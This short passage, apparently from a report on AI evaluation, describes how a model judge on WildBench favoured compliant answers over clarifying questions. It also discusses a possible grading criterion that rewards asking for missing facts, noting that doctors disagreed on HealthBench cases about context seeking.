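Clarifying questions fared badly too. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public test that relies on a model judge. Six were ambiguous requests where at least one model asked what the user meant, and that reply lost in five of the six. The sample is small, but clarifying questions also scored lower in the researchers' larger test. On 21 of the 50 prompts, some models complied and others did not, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied.

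Answer D, which asks questions, might score poorly with such a judge. A criterion that rewards asking for missing facts could prevent that, and would support training a model to ask. However, doctors would not apply that criterion uniformly either, since they disagreed most often on the HealthBench cases about context seeking.
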